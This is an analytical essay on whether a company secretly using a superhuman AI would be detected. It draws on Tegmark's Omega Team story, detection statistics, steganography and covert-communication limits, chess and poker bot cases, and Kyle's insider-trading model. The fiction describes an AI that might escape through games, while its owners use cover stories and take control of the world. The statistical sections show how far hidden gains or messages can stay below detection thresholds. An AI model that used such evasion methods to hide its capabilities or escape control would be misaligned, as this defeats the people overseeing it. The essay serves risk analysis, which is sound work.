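# Would a Company That Secretly Used a Superhuman AI Give Itself Away?

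## The argument that using a hidden AI gives it away

A company that builds a powerful AI system does not have to tell anyone. It can train, test and run the system on its own computers while customers, rivals and governments see only the weaker products it sells. This secrecy is most worrying if the AI is superhuman, meaning that it outperforms the best human experts at most intellectual work of economic or strategic value. A hidden capability is anything such a system can do that people outside the company do not know about. One argument for worrying less is that the company has to use the AI to gain anything from it, and that use will be visible to outsiders.

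Less capable AI systems that are hidden or partly hidden already exist. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that the two companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, but that these models have yet to surpass human intellect in virtually every field. The only known examples of a company secretly exploiting a superhuman AI are fictional.

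### The Omega Team

Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, begins his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with the story of the Omega Team, which the magazine Nautilus reprinted as *The Last Invention of Man*. The Omegas are a small group inside an ordinary technology company. Their colleagues think they are dreamers who are decades away from building a general AI, and the Omegas encourage that belief. One Friday morning they start up Prometheus, an AI they have developed to excel at one skill, programming other AI systems. By two in the afternoon it has redesigned itself several times and far exceeded their benchmarks, and by nightfall they have put it to work earning money.

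The Omegas' first market is Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for chores such as transcribing a recording or describing a web page. Prometheus can handle about half the categories of task, and a customer who gets a good transcript can't tell who typed it. The Omegas have spent months opening thousands of accounts under invented names. For each dollar they spend on rented computers they get back more than two, typically after about eight hours, so their money doubles three times a day. Their income levels off at about $1 million a day, because they are using up the supply of tasks and taking more would draw attention.

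In choosing their next product, they pass over the stock market, where they expect worse returns than from selling their own products. Computer games look better, since they estimate that $1 million of computing could produce a game that brings in $250 million in a week. But a game has to run on the buyer's machine, with full access to the hardware. Prometheus might use the game to escape, and a skilled player might take the code apart and get curious about what was inside. The risk of escape also keeps them out of the rest of the software market, which is worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

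So they start a media company that streams animated series, which have no on-screen actors for journalists to interview. The company claims to buy the series from independent producers in places like Tiruchchirappalli and Yakutsk, where few journalists will go to check. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month. The company overtakes Netflix after two months, and after three it takes in over $100 million a day, a rate of more than $36 billion a year.

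That money pays for inventions. Engineers at scattered sites receive research reports that seem to come from colleagues elsewhere but are written by Prometheus. Within two years they are making better computer hardware than any before it, which the Omegas keep for themselves. Start-ups with no visible connection to one another sell other products, including a South Korean battery that stores twice the energy in half the mass, a cheap Finnish solar panel with double the usual efficiency, and a German wire that superconducts at room temperature. Prometheus files a large number of patent applications through proxies, and lawyers hide the common owner. The story ends with the Omegas in control of the planet.

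People in the story notice much of this. Commentators talk of a new golden age for science. Investment firms find that their trading algorithms have stopped working, as though someone were always a step ahead. Political analysts see the same seven slogans gaining support everywhere. When the media company takes off, some outsiders correctly speculate that it has strong AI. Tegmark deals with them in one sentence, saying that a small fraction of the company's revenue pays for a "fairly successful disinformation campaign". He adds details such as spokespeople in a Manhattan office and real screenwriters hired as decoys, but he gives no reason why the campaign should work on a rival studio, an intelligence agency or a stubborn reporter. It succeeds because the plot requires it, which is reasonable in a story meant to show what a superhuman AI might do, but it means that the Omegas' success is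 not evidence that such a secret would hold.

The Omegas stop at $1 million a day in one market, but within months they accept a hundred times as much in another. They can do this because a hit show has many more innocent explanations than a sudden flood of tireless, accurate typists. The public knows that some shows become hits and is used to hearing reasons why. Whether a company's earnings raise suspicion therefore depends on the market as well as the amount.

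The economist Robin Hanson questioned a different assumption. In *Tegmark's Book of Foom* he asked why anyone should expect one small team to find such a system and keep it secret while no other team comes close. He pointed out that technology has mostly improved gradually and that leading teams have usually had modest leads. A modest lead could make a hidden AI easier or harder to detect. Rivals only a little behind would have similar systems, so they would know what machine-made work looks like and suspect AI early. But the company would also gain less from its lead, and a small gain is easier to overlook.

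### Five premises

Without the disinformation campaign, the Omegas' success would have exposed them. The general argument runs as follows.

1. A hidden capability gives a company an advantage only if the company uses it.
2. Using it changes something that outsiders can see.
3. The change stands out from what outsiders expected of the company.
4. Observers work out the right cause.
5. They do so early enough to respond.

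It follows that a company can keep its AI secret or use it to gain an advantage, but it can't do much of both for long. Six terms make the steps of this argument more precise, and the story has examples of all or nearly all of them.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Using a hidden capability to gain money, knowledge, influence or better technology | The Omegas set Prometheus to work on paid chores |
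| Idle concealment | Keeping a capability hidden and making no use of it | The Omegas lock the server room and go back to their day jobs |
| Outputs | What a company does that outsiders can observe: sales, trades, products, papers, patents and effects on other people's systems | The cartoons, and the patents that proxies file |
| Baseline | The level and ordinary variation of an output that observers expect from a company without the hidden capability | What a new streaming site usually earns in its first three months |
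| Anomaly | A departure from the baseline too large to put down to ordinary variation | $100 million a day at a site three months old |
| Attribution | The step from noticing an anomaly to identifying its cause | A reporter flies to Yakutsk, finds no studio and concludes that a machine makes the cartoons |

The first premise is nearly true by definition. A hidden AI that sits unused brings in no money or knowledge, though a patient company may value the option of using it later. The rest of the argument consists of empirical claims, any of which could be false.

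The premise that using the AI changes a company's outputs is false when the gain stays inside the company, as when the AI's labour goes into building a better AI. Whether a change stands out depends on its size relative to the normal variation in the business. An extra $1 million a day would go unnoticed in the accounts of a company whose daily revenue varies between $95 million and $105 million, but it would be obvious at a company that takes in $2 million a day. The baseline can also shift, because observers who have watched an industry grow very fast for years will not be surprised by growth that would once have amazed them. If the hidden AI has been at work for some of those years, the baseline already includes its contribution.

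The argument needs all of these premises to be true, which makes it weaker than it sounds in a one-sentence summary. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the last four premises has a 0.9 probability of being true, given the ones before it. The probability that all four are true is then 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If each has a probability of 0.8 instead, the result is about 0.41.

On the other hand, a company that keeps exploiting its AI gives observers another chance every quarter. If they had a one-in-five chance of completing the chain in any given quarter, the secret would survive two years with probability 0.8⁸, about 0.17. This is why the conclusion includes the words "for long". But the calculation treats the quarters as independent, and a good cover story makes them dependent, because most people who believed in the producers in Yakutsk in March will still believe in them in June. A later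 discovery is also less likely to expose the company, because within a year of the launch the Omegas have news channels all over the globe, and a reporter who worked out the truth might well be on their payroll.

Whether a company gives itself away also depends on what observers have to find out. They can know that it has some edge without knowing that the edge is an AI. In the story, the investment firms know that somebody is beating them but have no idea who, while the people who speculate about the media company know who and guess correctly how. Knowing that a company has an edge is enough for some responses. A competitor can cut its prices or poach staff from a company whose success it cannot explain, and a competition authority can open a case on market share alone. But a government that wanted to inspect, restrain or seize the AI would first have to know it existed. The Omegas' chief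 executive warns his team that powerful governments would go as far as kidnapping to stop them or steal their code. By comparison, he risks little by being known as the owner of a hit streaming site.

When a company already sells AI, everyone will attribute its successes to AI from the start, but they cannot easily tell whether a given success came from a model the company sells or a much better one it keeps to itself. Mills mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician presented with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude, and hundreds of mathematical results that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce. Outsiders know that unreleased models contributed to this work. If it had been published under human names alone, they would have seen an anomaly and had to work out the cause themselves.

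### The case that a company could keep the secret

The main statement of the opposing view is *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose topics include global risks. The essay considers a company whose AI systems speed up its AI research so much that they soon surpass humans in every domain of interest, a process known as an intelligence explosion. It calls a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

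Such a company would have many reasons to keep quiet. News of an intelligence explosion might push rivals to race harder, lead hostile states to attempt theft, or frighten the public into demanding a halt. The company's own government might slow the project down or nationalise it. The company would also lose less by keeping quiet than it would today, because if it uses its best AI for research, it has less need to release that AI to customers.

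The author grants that there are obstacles, though none seems fatal to secrecy. Training might require contact with customers. Foreign intelligence services would probably find out. Employees talk, data centres are visible from space, and a company that needs billions of dollars can raise them more easily if it shows investors what it has. The reply on employees is the most original part of the essay. The author describes the conditions a dictatorship would like to impose on a secret weapons team, where nobody leaves the site for years, interrogations are routine and a censor reads every note. Such a regime is expensive and slows the work when the researchers are human, but it is cheap with AI workers, because they cannot leave the building and the company can record all their inputs and outputs and wipe their memories at will. A handful of scientists could then direct thousands of AI workers,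 while the staff they displace move to other teams to avoid a wave of departures that would set people talking.

The essay addresses the five premises most directly when it discusses money. The author guesses that an intelligence explosion might cost from $70 million to $2 trillion and works with a range of $10 billion to $100 billion. Private investors have funded projects on that scale. The Channel Tunnel cost about $21 billion in present-day money, the Gorgon gas project in Australia cost about $54 billion, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025. The author admits to not having looked deeply into the older examples, and the tunnel's investors knew what they were funding, which investors in a secret AI project might not. But the essay also suggests that the company could fund itself by continuing to sell less capable models, which cost less to run and need less security. Or the company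 could turn to industries that earn an extremely high return on each person's intellectual labour, such as quantitative finance, and give them limited access to its best models, sell them specialised ones, or compete with them directly.

Some of these routes are safer than others. A company known for selling AI models arouses no suspicion by selling more of them. If the hidden AI has no part in making them, the company earns money without exploiting it. If the hidden AI does help, the models get better and cheaper, as everyone expects. The author suggests in a footnote that such a company could offer small, cheap models that match the best on public sale and keep most of its computers for the secret work. Using the hidden AI this way does change outputs, but nothing stands out from the baseline.

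Finance is riskier because giving a trading partner access to the best model means more people know something, and unusual trading profits attract attention. A company that entered such industries itself would soon be in the Omegas' position, having to explain its success and maintain a cover story. One commenter under the essay doubted that the profits would be so large, since cheap models can do much of the work that expensive ones do. If so, the secret is worth less to the company, and outsiders have less to notice.

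The essay's other strong point is that an intelligence explosion might need only a few months, and most of the data centres would be built before it began. A data centre serving a weak public model looks much like one running a powerful private model. An outsider might notice that a company has more computing power than its public products need, but the author thinks this would be very hard, because the outsider would need to know how much computing each model takes and how much customers use it. A company that had stopped releasing models could always claim that its latest one misbehaved and needed more work. If an employee raised the alarm, people might dismiss the claim as more AI hype. A commenter replied that logs of the AI at work, or enough internal correspondence, could be convincing, and the author came somewhat closer to agreeing.

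Daniel Kokotajlo is more confident that a company would keep such an AI secret. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he considers an AI at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task, and predicts that by default its existence would stay a closely guarded secret for some months. He guesses that the public typically hears of a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists, and he expects company leaders to try to lengthen that delay. He allows that he could be wrong if training such an AI requires millions of interactions with customers. He also thinks the Chinese government would find out regardless, and notes that the Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from the US Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Anyone who claims that outsiders would notice a hidden AI should therefore specify which outsiders.

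*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use their own AI systems internally, contains the boldest claim of the group, that the power a company built up through an internal intelligence explosion could be "virtually impossible to detect from the outside". Its reason is that the gains could come almost entirely from better software, without the large hardware purchases that have alerted outsiders until now. That reason concerns a company's inputs, whereas the five premises concern its outputs. The primer's next paragraph describes a small number of firms outcompeting human businesses in virtually any sector they choose to enter. A company doing that would be about as conspicuous as the Omegas in their third month. The claim is plausible while the company is only building up its strength, but much less so once it starts to use that strength in public.

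The forum essay assumed in 2025 that AI companies rarely have internal models much better than their public ones. If Mills is right, that is no longer true of Anthropic and OpenAI. Outsiders have learned of such models in several ways. In March 2026, a faulty default setting in Anthropic's content management system left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to anyone, including drafts announcing a model called Claude Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). In August, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report a "Model 2" that appears to be stronger than Mythos and that it had no plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mills also had more than two dozen sources willing to talk.

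None of these disclosures began with an outsider trying to explain Anthropic's sales. They are poor tests of the five premises, since Anthropic was already testing Mythos with selected customers when the drafts leaked, and it revealed Model 2's existence voluntarily. They are better evidence on whether a company can keep its people and documents from revealing a secret, and on that question they count against the essay, at least while most of the workforce is human.

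## How large a gain must be before outsiders can detect it

The third premise is that the change stands out. This depends partly on the size of the gain, because an observer can only notice a gain that is large compared with the ordinary ups and downs in a company's results.

Take an output such as monthly revenue growth, and suppose it varies around its baseline with a standard deviation of σ, which is roughly the size of a typical month's departure from the average. Then the company puts its hidden AI to work and adds δ to the output every month. After n months the gains have added up to nδ. The random ups and downs have added up too, but they partly cancel, so their sum is typically only about σ√n. Dividing the first by the second gives the z-score, the usual measure of how far a result lies outside the range of luck:

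z = nδ / (σ√n) = δ√n / σ

A company with no hidden AI gets a z-score above 3 by luck about once in 740 tries, so 3 is a reasonable alarm threshold. Solving for the gain at z = 3 shows that a company reaches the threshold when it gains 3σ/√n a month, or 3σ√n in total over n months.

Suppose monthly growth varies by 5 percentage points. An observer with one month of data will miss an excess of up to 15 points. With a year of data, the observer will miss up to 4.3 points a month, or 52 in total. With three years, the monthly limit falls to 2.5 points, but the total rises to 90. A company that spreads its gains over four times as long can gain half as much each month and twice as much in total without being detected. The total has no upper limit if the company keeps spreading its gains over a longer period.

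Because growth compounds, these gains are larger than they look. A company that would otherwise not have grown ends one year two-thirds bigger, or ends three years at almost two and a half times its original size. But a company at the limit still has an even chance of being detected, because luck is as likely to push its growth above the detection threshold as to keep it below. To cut that chance to about 2%, the company would have to keep its gain to a third of the limit, or 17 points in a year.

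### Square-root laws for hidden messages

The same pattern appears in steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something innocent, such as the pixels of a photograph. Mathematicians have proved that it holds there against every possible detector, not just this one test. The central result is that the amount someone can hide securely grows with the square root of the space available (Ker 2010, *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*).

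In the simplest version of his theorem, a picture has n pixels, each of which is independently black or white with fixed odds. The hider alters m of them, which shifts the odds for those pixels, and a detector counts the white ones. The alterations shift the count by an amount proportional to m, while chance shifts it by an amount proportional to √n. If m grows faster than √n, the detector's error rate approaches zero as the picture gets larger. If m grows more slowly, every detector ends up close to guessing. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) gives the example of a picture four times as large, which can hide twice as much, or half as much per pixel. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, Ker, Pevný, Kodovský and colleagues (2008) tested three real hiding methods on digital images against four detection methods, and the results agreed closely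 with the law.

*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proves a similar law for radio. Alice transmits to Bob while a warden, Willie, listens and tries to tell whether there is any signal in the noise. Willie can raise a false alarm (with probability α) or miss a transmission (with probability β), and if α + β is close to 1, he is doing little better than guessing. For a weak signal of power P in noise of power N, each reading gives Willie evidence of about P²/4N², and n readings give him n times that. To keep the total constant as n grows, Alice must cut her power in proportion to 1/√n. The number of bits she can send per reading shrinks in the same proportion, so over n readings she can send about √n bits. If she tries to send more than that, then in the long run either Willie detects her or Bob can't read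 the message.

Applying these theorems to a company is an analogy. They describe what happens as n grows without limit, and a company produces only twelve monthly results a year, compared with the hundreds of thousands of pixels in a photograph. The theorems also assume that Willie knows exactly what ordinary noise looks like, and nobody knows that about a company. *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (2024) extends the analysis to noise that does not follow a bell curve. This is a little closer to business, where extreme months are common, but those months usually have causes, which often last into the next month.

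The law also has exceptions. Ker pointed out that a hider who knows the exact statistics of ordinary pictures can match them and so hide an amount proportional to n without any risk. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, thought this unlikely for real pictures because neither side knows the statistics perfectly. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking the law "with a pinch of salt", because researchers have derived both square-root and proportional limits, depending on what they count as a realistic method. In business, the closest equivalent to a perfect match would be a company whose AI did exactly the work its staff used to do, at the same pace and to the same standard. Its sales, papers and products would look normal indefinitely. But it would gain only the saved wages, which is a poor use of a superhuman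 AI, and anyone who could see its profit margins might become suspicious.

### Checking every month

In practice, observers check each new result as it arrives rather than doing one calculation at the end of the year, and they don't know when the AI started work, if it ever did. The standard tool for this is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which keeps a running score. If a month's result exceeds the baseline by x, observers add (δ/σ²)(x − δ/2) to the score, where δ is the size of gain they are looking for. A month therefore counts as evidence of a hidden gain if x is more than δ/2, and as evidence against one if x is less. The score never drops below zero, so years of ordinary results don't delay the detection of a later gain. When the score passes a threshold, observers raise the alarm.

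Once the hidden gain begins, x averages δ, so the score climbs by about δ²/2σ² a month. The threshold depends on how many false alarms the observer will put up with. If γ is the average time between false alarms, the threshold is roughly ln γ, and dividing it by the monthly climb gives the delay:

average delay ≈ ln γ / (δ²/2σ²)

*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) credits the rule to Gary Lorden. With one false alarm in 1,000 months, ln γ is 6.9. A gain of one σ a month then takes about 14 months to detect, and a gain of two σ takes about 3.5 months.

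The rule is rough, especially for small gains. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) uses exact formulas for an observer who watches continuously. These give 10.5 months to detect a gain of one σ and 3.3 months for two. The table applies them to the company whose growth varies by 5 points a month, again with one false alarm in 1,000 months.

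| Extra growth per month | Average time to the alarm | Total gained by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 3.3 months | 33 points |
| 5 points | 10.5 months | 52 points |
| 2.5 points | 31 months | 78 points |
| 1 point | 9 years | 111 points |
| 0.5 points | 20 years | 121 points |

A company that takes too much each month loses most of the total gain it could have had, but taking very little also reduces the total. At a quarter of a point a month, the total falls back to about 108 points, because the observer would soon have raised a false alarm anyway. Both papers by Ramtin and colleagues consider an adversary who knows the observer's false-alarm rate and chooses the size of the change accordingly. The detection delay can then grow in proportion to γ instead of its logarithm, which makes the alarm nearly useless. In the continuous case, the most damage the adversary can do before detection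 grows with √γ. An observer who can't tolerate false alarms therefore lets a patient company gain more before it is detected.

For larger gains, reducing false alarms adds fairly little delay. An observer who watched 1,000 companies with the setting above would get about one false alarm a month. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer would raise the delay in detecting a gain of one σ from 10.5 months to about 20.

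### When the limits do not hold

All these calculations assume that the observer knows the baseline, which nobody does for a young company in a new industry. Radio has the same problem. According to *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017), a sender can transmit covertly at a constant rate indefinitely if the observer is unsure how strong the noise is. This applies to companies too, because random fluctuations average out over time but an error in the baseline stays the same every month.

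Suppose observers' estimate of a company's normal growth is typically off by u points. The most the company can gain before z reaches 3 is then 3√(σ²/n + u²) points a month, which never falls below 3u however long they watch. If u is only 2 points, the company in the example can gain 6.5 points a month for three years instead of 2.5, for a total of 234 points instead of 90. It can gain 6 points a month indefinitely without z reaching 3. An error of 2 points seems modest for a fast-growing company, so the square-root limit probably overstates how easily observers can detect a gain.

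A steady gain also becomes harder to detect if observers use a moving baseline. If they treat the last twelve months as normal, the baseline fully includes the AI's contribution after a year, and the gain no longer stands out. Comparing the company with its rivals helps because it removes the effect of an industry-wide boom, but it helps less if the rivals also have hidden AIs.

Observers can detect a smaller gain by watching several outputs together. If the AI lifts k outputs equally relative to their usual variation, and the outputs vary independently, z goes up by a factor of √k. Tracking a company's revenue, patents, papers and product releases together could therefore halve the gain it can make in each without being detected. That figure is optimistic, because these outputs often have good years together. Combining weak evidence is also hard in practice. *Steganographer Identification*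 (2019) describes the equivalent problem with pictures, where someone spreads a hidden message over some of a large batch and a detector has to combine the evidence from the whole batch. Ker's list of what researchers did not yet know in 2010 included how to do this well.

The company can hide a larger total gain by splitting it among businesses that nobody knows are linked, as the Omegas did with their start-ups. Suppose it has 16 start-ups, each with monthly profits that have a standard deviation of $1 million. Each can gain about $10.4 million over a year before it reaches a z-score of 3, for a total of $166 million. If an observer knew that they had one owner and added up their profits, the fluctuations would partly cancel, and the total would reach the same z-score at $42 million. Detection therefore depends heavily on ownership records. But each new front needs staff, lawyers and bank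 accounts, any of which could expose it without any statistical analysis.

An advantage that compounds is harder to keep within the limits. Suppose the AI adds half a point to growth in its first month and its contribution doubles every six months. With the same 5-point variation, z is 0.7 after one year, 2.5 after two and 8.6 after three. The gain would go from undetectable to unmistakable in little more than a year. The company could avoid this by holding its outputs down, but it would then have to leave more and more of the AI's ability unused or use it only where outsiders can't see. Even if the company did not hold back, outsiders might detect the gain late. By the time z passed 3, a little over two years in, the AI's monthly contribution would already be about eighteen times its initial size.

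### Chess engines and poker bots

Games offer a real-world check on this reasoning, because for years people have secretly used programs that play better than they do. In chess, these programs are superhuman. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, told the Los Angeles Times in *A top expert on chess cheating explains how AI has transformed human play* (2022) that ordinary phone software can beat any human player. Chess is also unusually easy to monitor. Organisers can record every move, and a player's rating predicts how well he should play, so observers have a far better baseline than they would for a company.

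Regan built a detection system that uses both. FIDE, the international chess federation, recognises two stages, called screening and the full test (Regan, *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, 2025). Screening measures how often a player's moves agree with the engine's and how much the player's other moves worsened their position. Regan puts the result on the same scale as the number of heads in 100 coin flips, so 50 is normal and 65 is three standard deviations above it (*Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, 2022). The full test produces a z-score, which under FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) measures the gap between a player's performance and the play expected from an honest player with a comparable rating. A score above the official threshold creates a presumption of cheating, whether it comes from one game or a series.

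The threshold is much higher than 3. Under FIDE's 2022 rules, a z-score had to reach 5 to count on its own in over-the-board play, though 2.5 was enough to support other evidence. An honest player would reach 5 by luck about once in 3.5 million tries. FIDE has to be this strict because so many honest people play chess. With a threshold of 3, every 100,000 honest performances would lead to about 135 false accusations. Anyone who screened the world's companies for hidden superhuman AIs would have the same problem, and would be looking for something much rarer than a chess cheat. If observers set the threshold at 5, the company with 5-point swings in growth could gain 87 points in a year undetected, instead of 52.

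Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, measured how much a cheat gains by consulting a chess engine only occasionally. He had two weakened copies of the chess program Stockfish play each other at the level of a human slightly past the beginner stage, while a full-strength copy occasionally told White what to play. He averaged each result over a million games. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, White scored 0.51 a game without help. One well-timed piece of advice per game raised this to 0.71, and two raised it to 0.82. Most of the gain came from the timing, since five consultations at random moments raised White's score only to 0.585. Humans are worse than programs at turning a good position into a win, and Keren's cautious estimate for a human with one consultation is 0.63.

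Keren's result shows that a large gain can leave little evidence, unlike in the simple model of a company, where the evidence grows with the gain. In a game of forty moves, taking one move from the engine hardly changes how closely a player matches it, yet that move can be worth a fifth of a point. A company might similarly get much of the value of a hidden AI from a few decisions a year, such as which project to cancel or how much to bid for a competitor, while everything else it did looked like ordinary human work.

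The benefit would still appear in the results. The standard deviation of a single game's score is at most 0.5, so a player who gained 0.2 a game would be expected to reach a z-score of 3 within about 56 games with White. With the gain Keren estimates for humans, it would take up to about 156. But a young player who had improved would produce the same results, so the drifting baseline is a problem here too.

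So a normal test result is only weak evidence that a player didn't cheat. In 2022 Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked player, alleged that Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old who had recently beaten him, had cheated more than he had publicly admitted. Regan found that Niemann's recent play was within the expected range for his rating, but Time reported that Regan was not exonerating him. The methods work better against people who cheat carelessly or often. According to Keren, the website Chess.com closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair-play rules, but nobody has a comparable figure for the accounts it misses.

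A gain is harder to detect in poker, because the cards add so much luck to every result. Chellel, Rudnitsky and Swarovskaya (2024), in *The Russian Bot Army That Conquered Online Poker*, investigated a Siberian group called Bot Farm Corporation for Bloomberg Businessweek. Mathematically gifted students had developed software that beat human players and made significant profits. The group absorbed rivals and sold franchises, according to Card Player's *New Report Details Major Siberian Poker Bot Operation*. Bloomberg's story, also carried in Bloomberg Law's *AI-Powered Russian Bots Are Upending the World of Online Poker* (2024), goes back to 2013, eleven years before it was published, when a Russian professional took an interest in another player's boasts in a chatroom.

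Poker sites were hunting for bots throughout, and the bots' effect on the game was known. Newser's *Bots Threaten the Future of Online Poker* (2024) relays Chellel's account of casual players quitting because they were tired of losing. Yet these players could not easily tell who was beating them. In *Poker bots have invaded online gambling*, an interview by Ryssdal, Hasan and McHenry (2024), Chellel says most people who have played online have probably faced a bot without knowing it.

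SEON, a company with fraud-detection tools to promote, gives more detailed figures for another ring. *Worried a poker bot farm is hiding on your iGaming site?* describes records of 60,000 sessions on 50 sites, with $3 million in winnings and another $675,000 in refunded fees. The records covered only a fraction of the ring's activity. The winnings come to $50 a session. If we guess that a session's result normally varies by $500, all 60,000 sessions together have a z-score of about 24, far more than luck could plausibly explain. A single site with an equal share would have 1,200 sessions and a z-score of 3.5, which is suspicious but well short of FIDE's threshold of 5. One account with 100 sessions would have a z-score of 1, and plenty of honest players do better. A data leak exposed the ring in the summer of 2020.

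## Trading profits

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, argued in a social media post in March 2026 that trading would be the easiest way to make money fast from a superhuman AI, "almost by definition". He expected that the first lab to build one would keep quiet about it for as long as it could, because trading would make more money than selling access. *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (2026), an AI-generated article from gentic.news, quotes the post. In *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, the newsletter writer magis expects the same silence from anyone who gets AI agents to trade well, since success in a competitive market is worth more than a few more followers.

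Trading profits come largely from other traders, who track their results closely, so traders might be the first to notice a secret AI. The Omegas put other products ahead of the stock market, but investment firms in the story still noticed that their own algorithms had stopped working. How much traders could learn depends on what a well-informed trade looks like to the trader on the other side.

### What a perfectly informed trader can earn

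The standard way to think about this is a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. *Insider trading, stochastic liquidity, and equilibrium prices* (Collin-Dufresne and Fos, 2016) calls it "seminal". In its simplest version, three kinds of participant trade one stock once.

The insider knows exactly what a share will be worth, while everyone else knows only that the value is centred on the current price, with a standard deviation of σv. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons that have nothing to do with the value, such as needing cash. Their orders add up to zero on average, with a standard deviation of σu shares. The market maker is a firm that takes the other side of every trade. It sees only the total of the orders, so it can't tell the insider's from the rest. Competition forces it to set prices at which it breaks even on average.

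Heavy net buying might mean that the insider has good news, so the market maker raises the price by λ for each share of net buying. Suppose the stock is worth d dollars more than its current price and the insider buys x shares. Her buying raises the price by λx, so her expected profit is x(d − λx). This is largest when x = d/2λ, which pushes the price halfway to the true value. Averaged over all the values the stock might have, she makes σv²/4λ.

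The noise traders pay for this. When they happen to buy u shares, they push the price up by λu for no good reason and overpay by λu² in total, which averages λσu². If the market maker breaks even, their average loss has to equal the insider's average gain:

λσu² = σv²/4λ, so λ = σv/(2σu)

Putting this value of λ back into the insider's profit gives

expected profit = σvσu/2

At this λ, the insider's orders vary as much as the noise traders' do, so half the variation in total orders comes from the insider's information. The price therefore reflects half of what the insider knows, meaning that the variance of everyone else's uncertainty about the stock's value falls by half.

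Suppose σv is $2 and σu is 100,000 shares. Then λ is a thousandth of a cent, so the price rises by $1 for every 100,000 shares of net buying. If the insider knows that the stock is worth $2 more than its price, she buys 100,000 shares, pays $1 more than the old price for each and makes $100,000. If she bought only 50,000, she would make $75,000. If she bought 200,000, she would drive the price up to the true value and make nothing. The formula also gives $100,000 as her average profit over all the cases.

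The insider already knows the exact value of the stock, so greater intelligence could not raise her profit. She can earn more only if the noise traders trade more or the market's estimates are further from the truth. To make $1 billion a year in such markets, she would need 10,000 trades like this one, or one in each of 40 stocks every trading day. A real AI would earn less per trade than the insider because it would have to forecast values, and even accurate advance news would not tell it the price. Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders?* (2026) describes a game in which AI models saw the next day's front page before they traded. Claude and ChatGPT made money, but the AIs took far more risk than suited the wealthy, middle-aged investor they were told to play. A superhuman AI would presumably size its bets better, but it still could not be sure how prices would react to news.

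Patience helps the insider, as it did in the last section. Kyle also solved a version in which trading goes on continuously until the value becomes public. The insider trades gradually and earns σvσu, twice as much as before, and by the end the price reflects everything she knows. The typical size of the noise traders' total orders grows with the square root of time, as it does for the total of a company's monthly ups and downs, so an insider whose information stays private for four times as long can earn twice as much from it.

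In both versions, the price reveals the information but not who had it. The market maker charges everyone a little more because any trader might be informed, so it doesn't need to find out which one is. But it does need to know how well informed a trader might be, and it would get this wrong if one were secretly using a superhuman AI.

Suppose the market maker thinks the insider's information is typically worth $1 a share when it is worth $2. It will set λ at half the correct level. The insider can then buy twice as many shares and make $200,000 a round on average, of which $50,000 comes from the noise traders and $150,000 from the market maker. If the market maker had been right about the insider, its results would have averaged zero with a standard deviation of $100,000 a round, so losses of $150,000 a round would reach a z-score of 3 after four rounds.

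The market maker would raise λ, halving the insider's profit back to $100,000. It would have detected the hidden advantage without learning whose it was or that it came from an AI. This calculation assumes that the AI trades the same stock in every round and that nothing else changes. A company that spread its trades over hundreds of stocks would give each market maker much less evidence. Still, the calculation supports the idea that traders would notice early, at least when a new competitor is much better informed than anyone they have met before.

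### Whether observers can spot informed trading

Researchers can also estimate Kyle's λ from real data by measuring how far prices move in response to orders. A high λ suggests that informed traders are active. Two other common measures are PIN, which estimates the probability that a trade comes from someone with private information, and the Amihud measure, which compares price changes with the value of shares traded.

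To check whether these measures work, researchers need to know when informed people were trading. In the US, an investor who acquires more than 5% of a company's shares and wants to influence how it is run must file a Schedule 13D, which lists recent purchases. Before filing, such an activist has valuable private information, because news that it is targeting a company usually raises the share price. *Do prices reveal the presence of informed trading?* (Collin-Dufresne and Fos, 2012) used these filings to test how the measures behaved on days when activists were buying.

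When activists traded aggressively, all three measures (λ, PIN and the Amihud measure) wrongly indicated less informed trading than usual. Prices did rise on those days, as Kyle's model predicts. The version published in 2015 gives two explanations. The activists chose times when the stock was easy to trade, and they used limit orders, naming a price and waiting for someone to accept it instead of taking whatever price was on offer. A superhuman AI could surely time its trades and use limit orders in the same way.

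This is strong evidence against detection by an outsider who scans public market data for signs of a well-informed trader. Collin-Dufresne and Fos knew which days to examine only because the activists later had to report their trades. The evidence is weaker for the market maker in the example, which looks at its own losses, and it hardly matters for a regulator who can look up the buyer's name.

### How long an edge lasts

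Even if nobody identifies the trader, the edge may not last, because rivals may find it independently or use up the same opportunities through their own trading. The most famous exception is Medallion, a fund that the mathematician Jim Simons and his colleagues created at Renaissance Technologies. According to The Currency, the Medallion team has been using a computer-based strategy to exploit some market inefficiency for almost 30 years, and no outsider knows how it works. The fund did so well that Simons and his colleagues removed outside investors and kept the returns for themselves.

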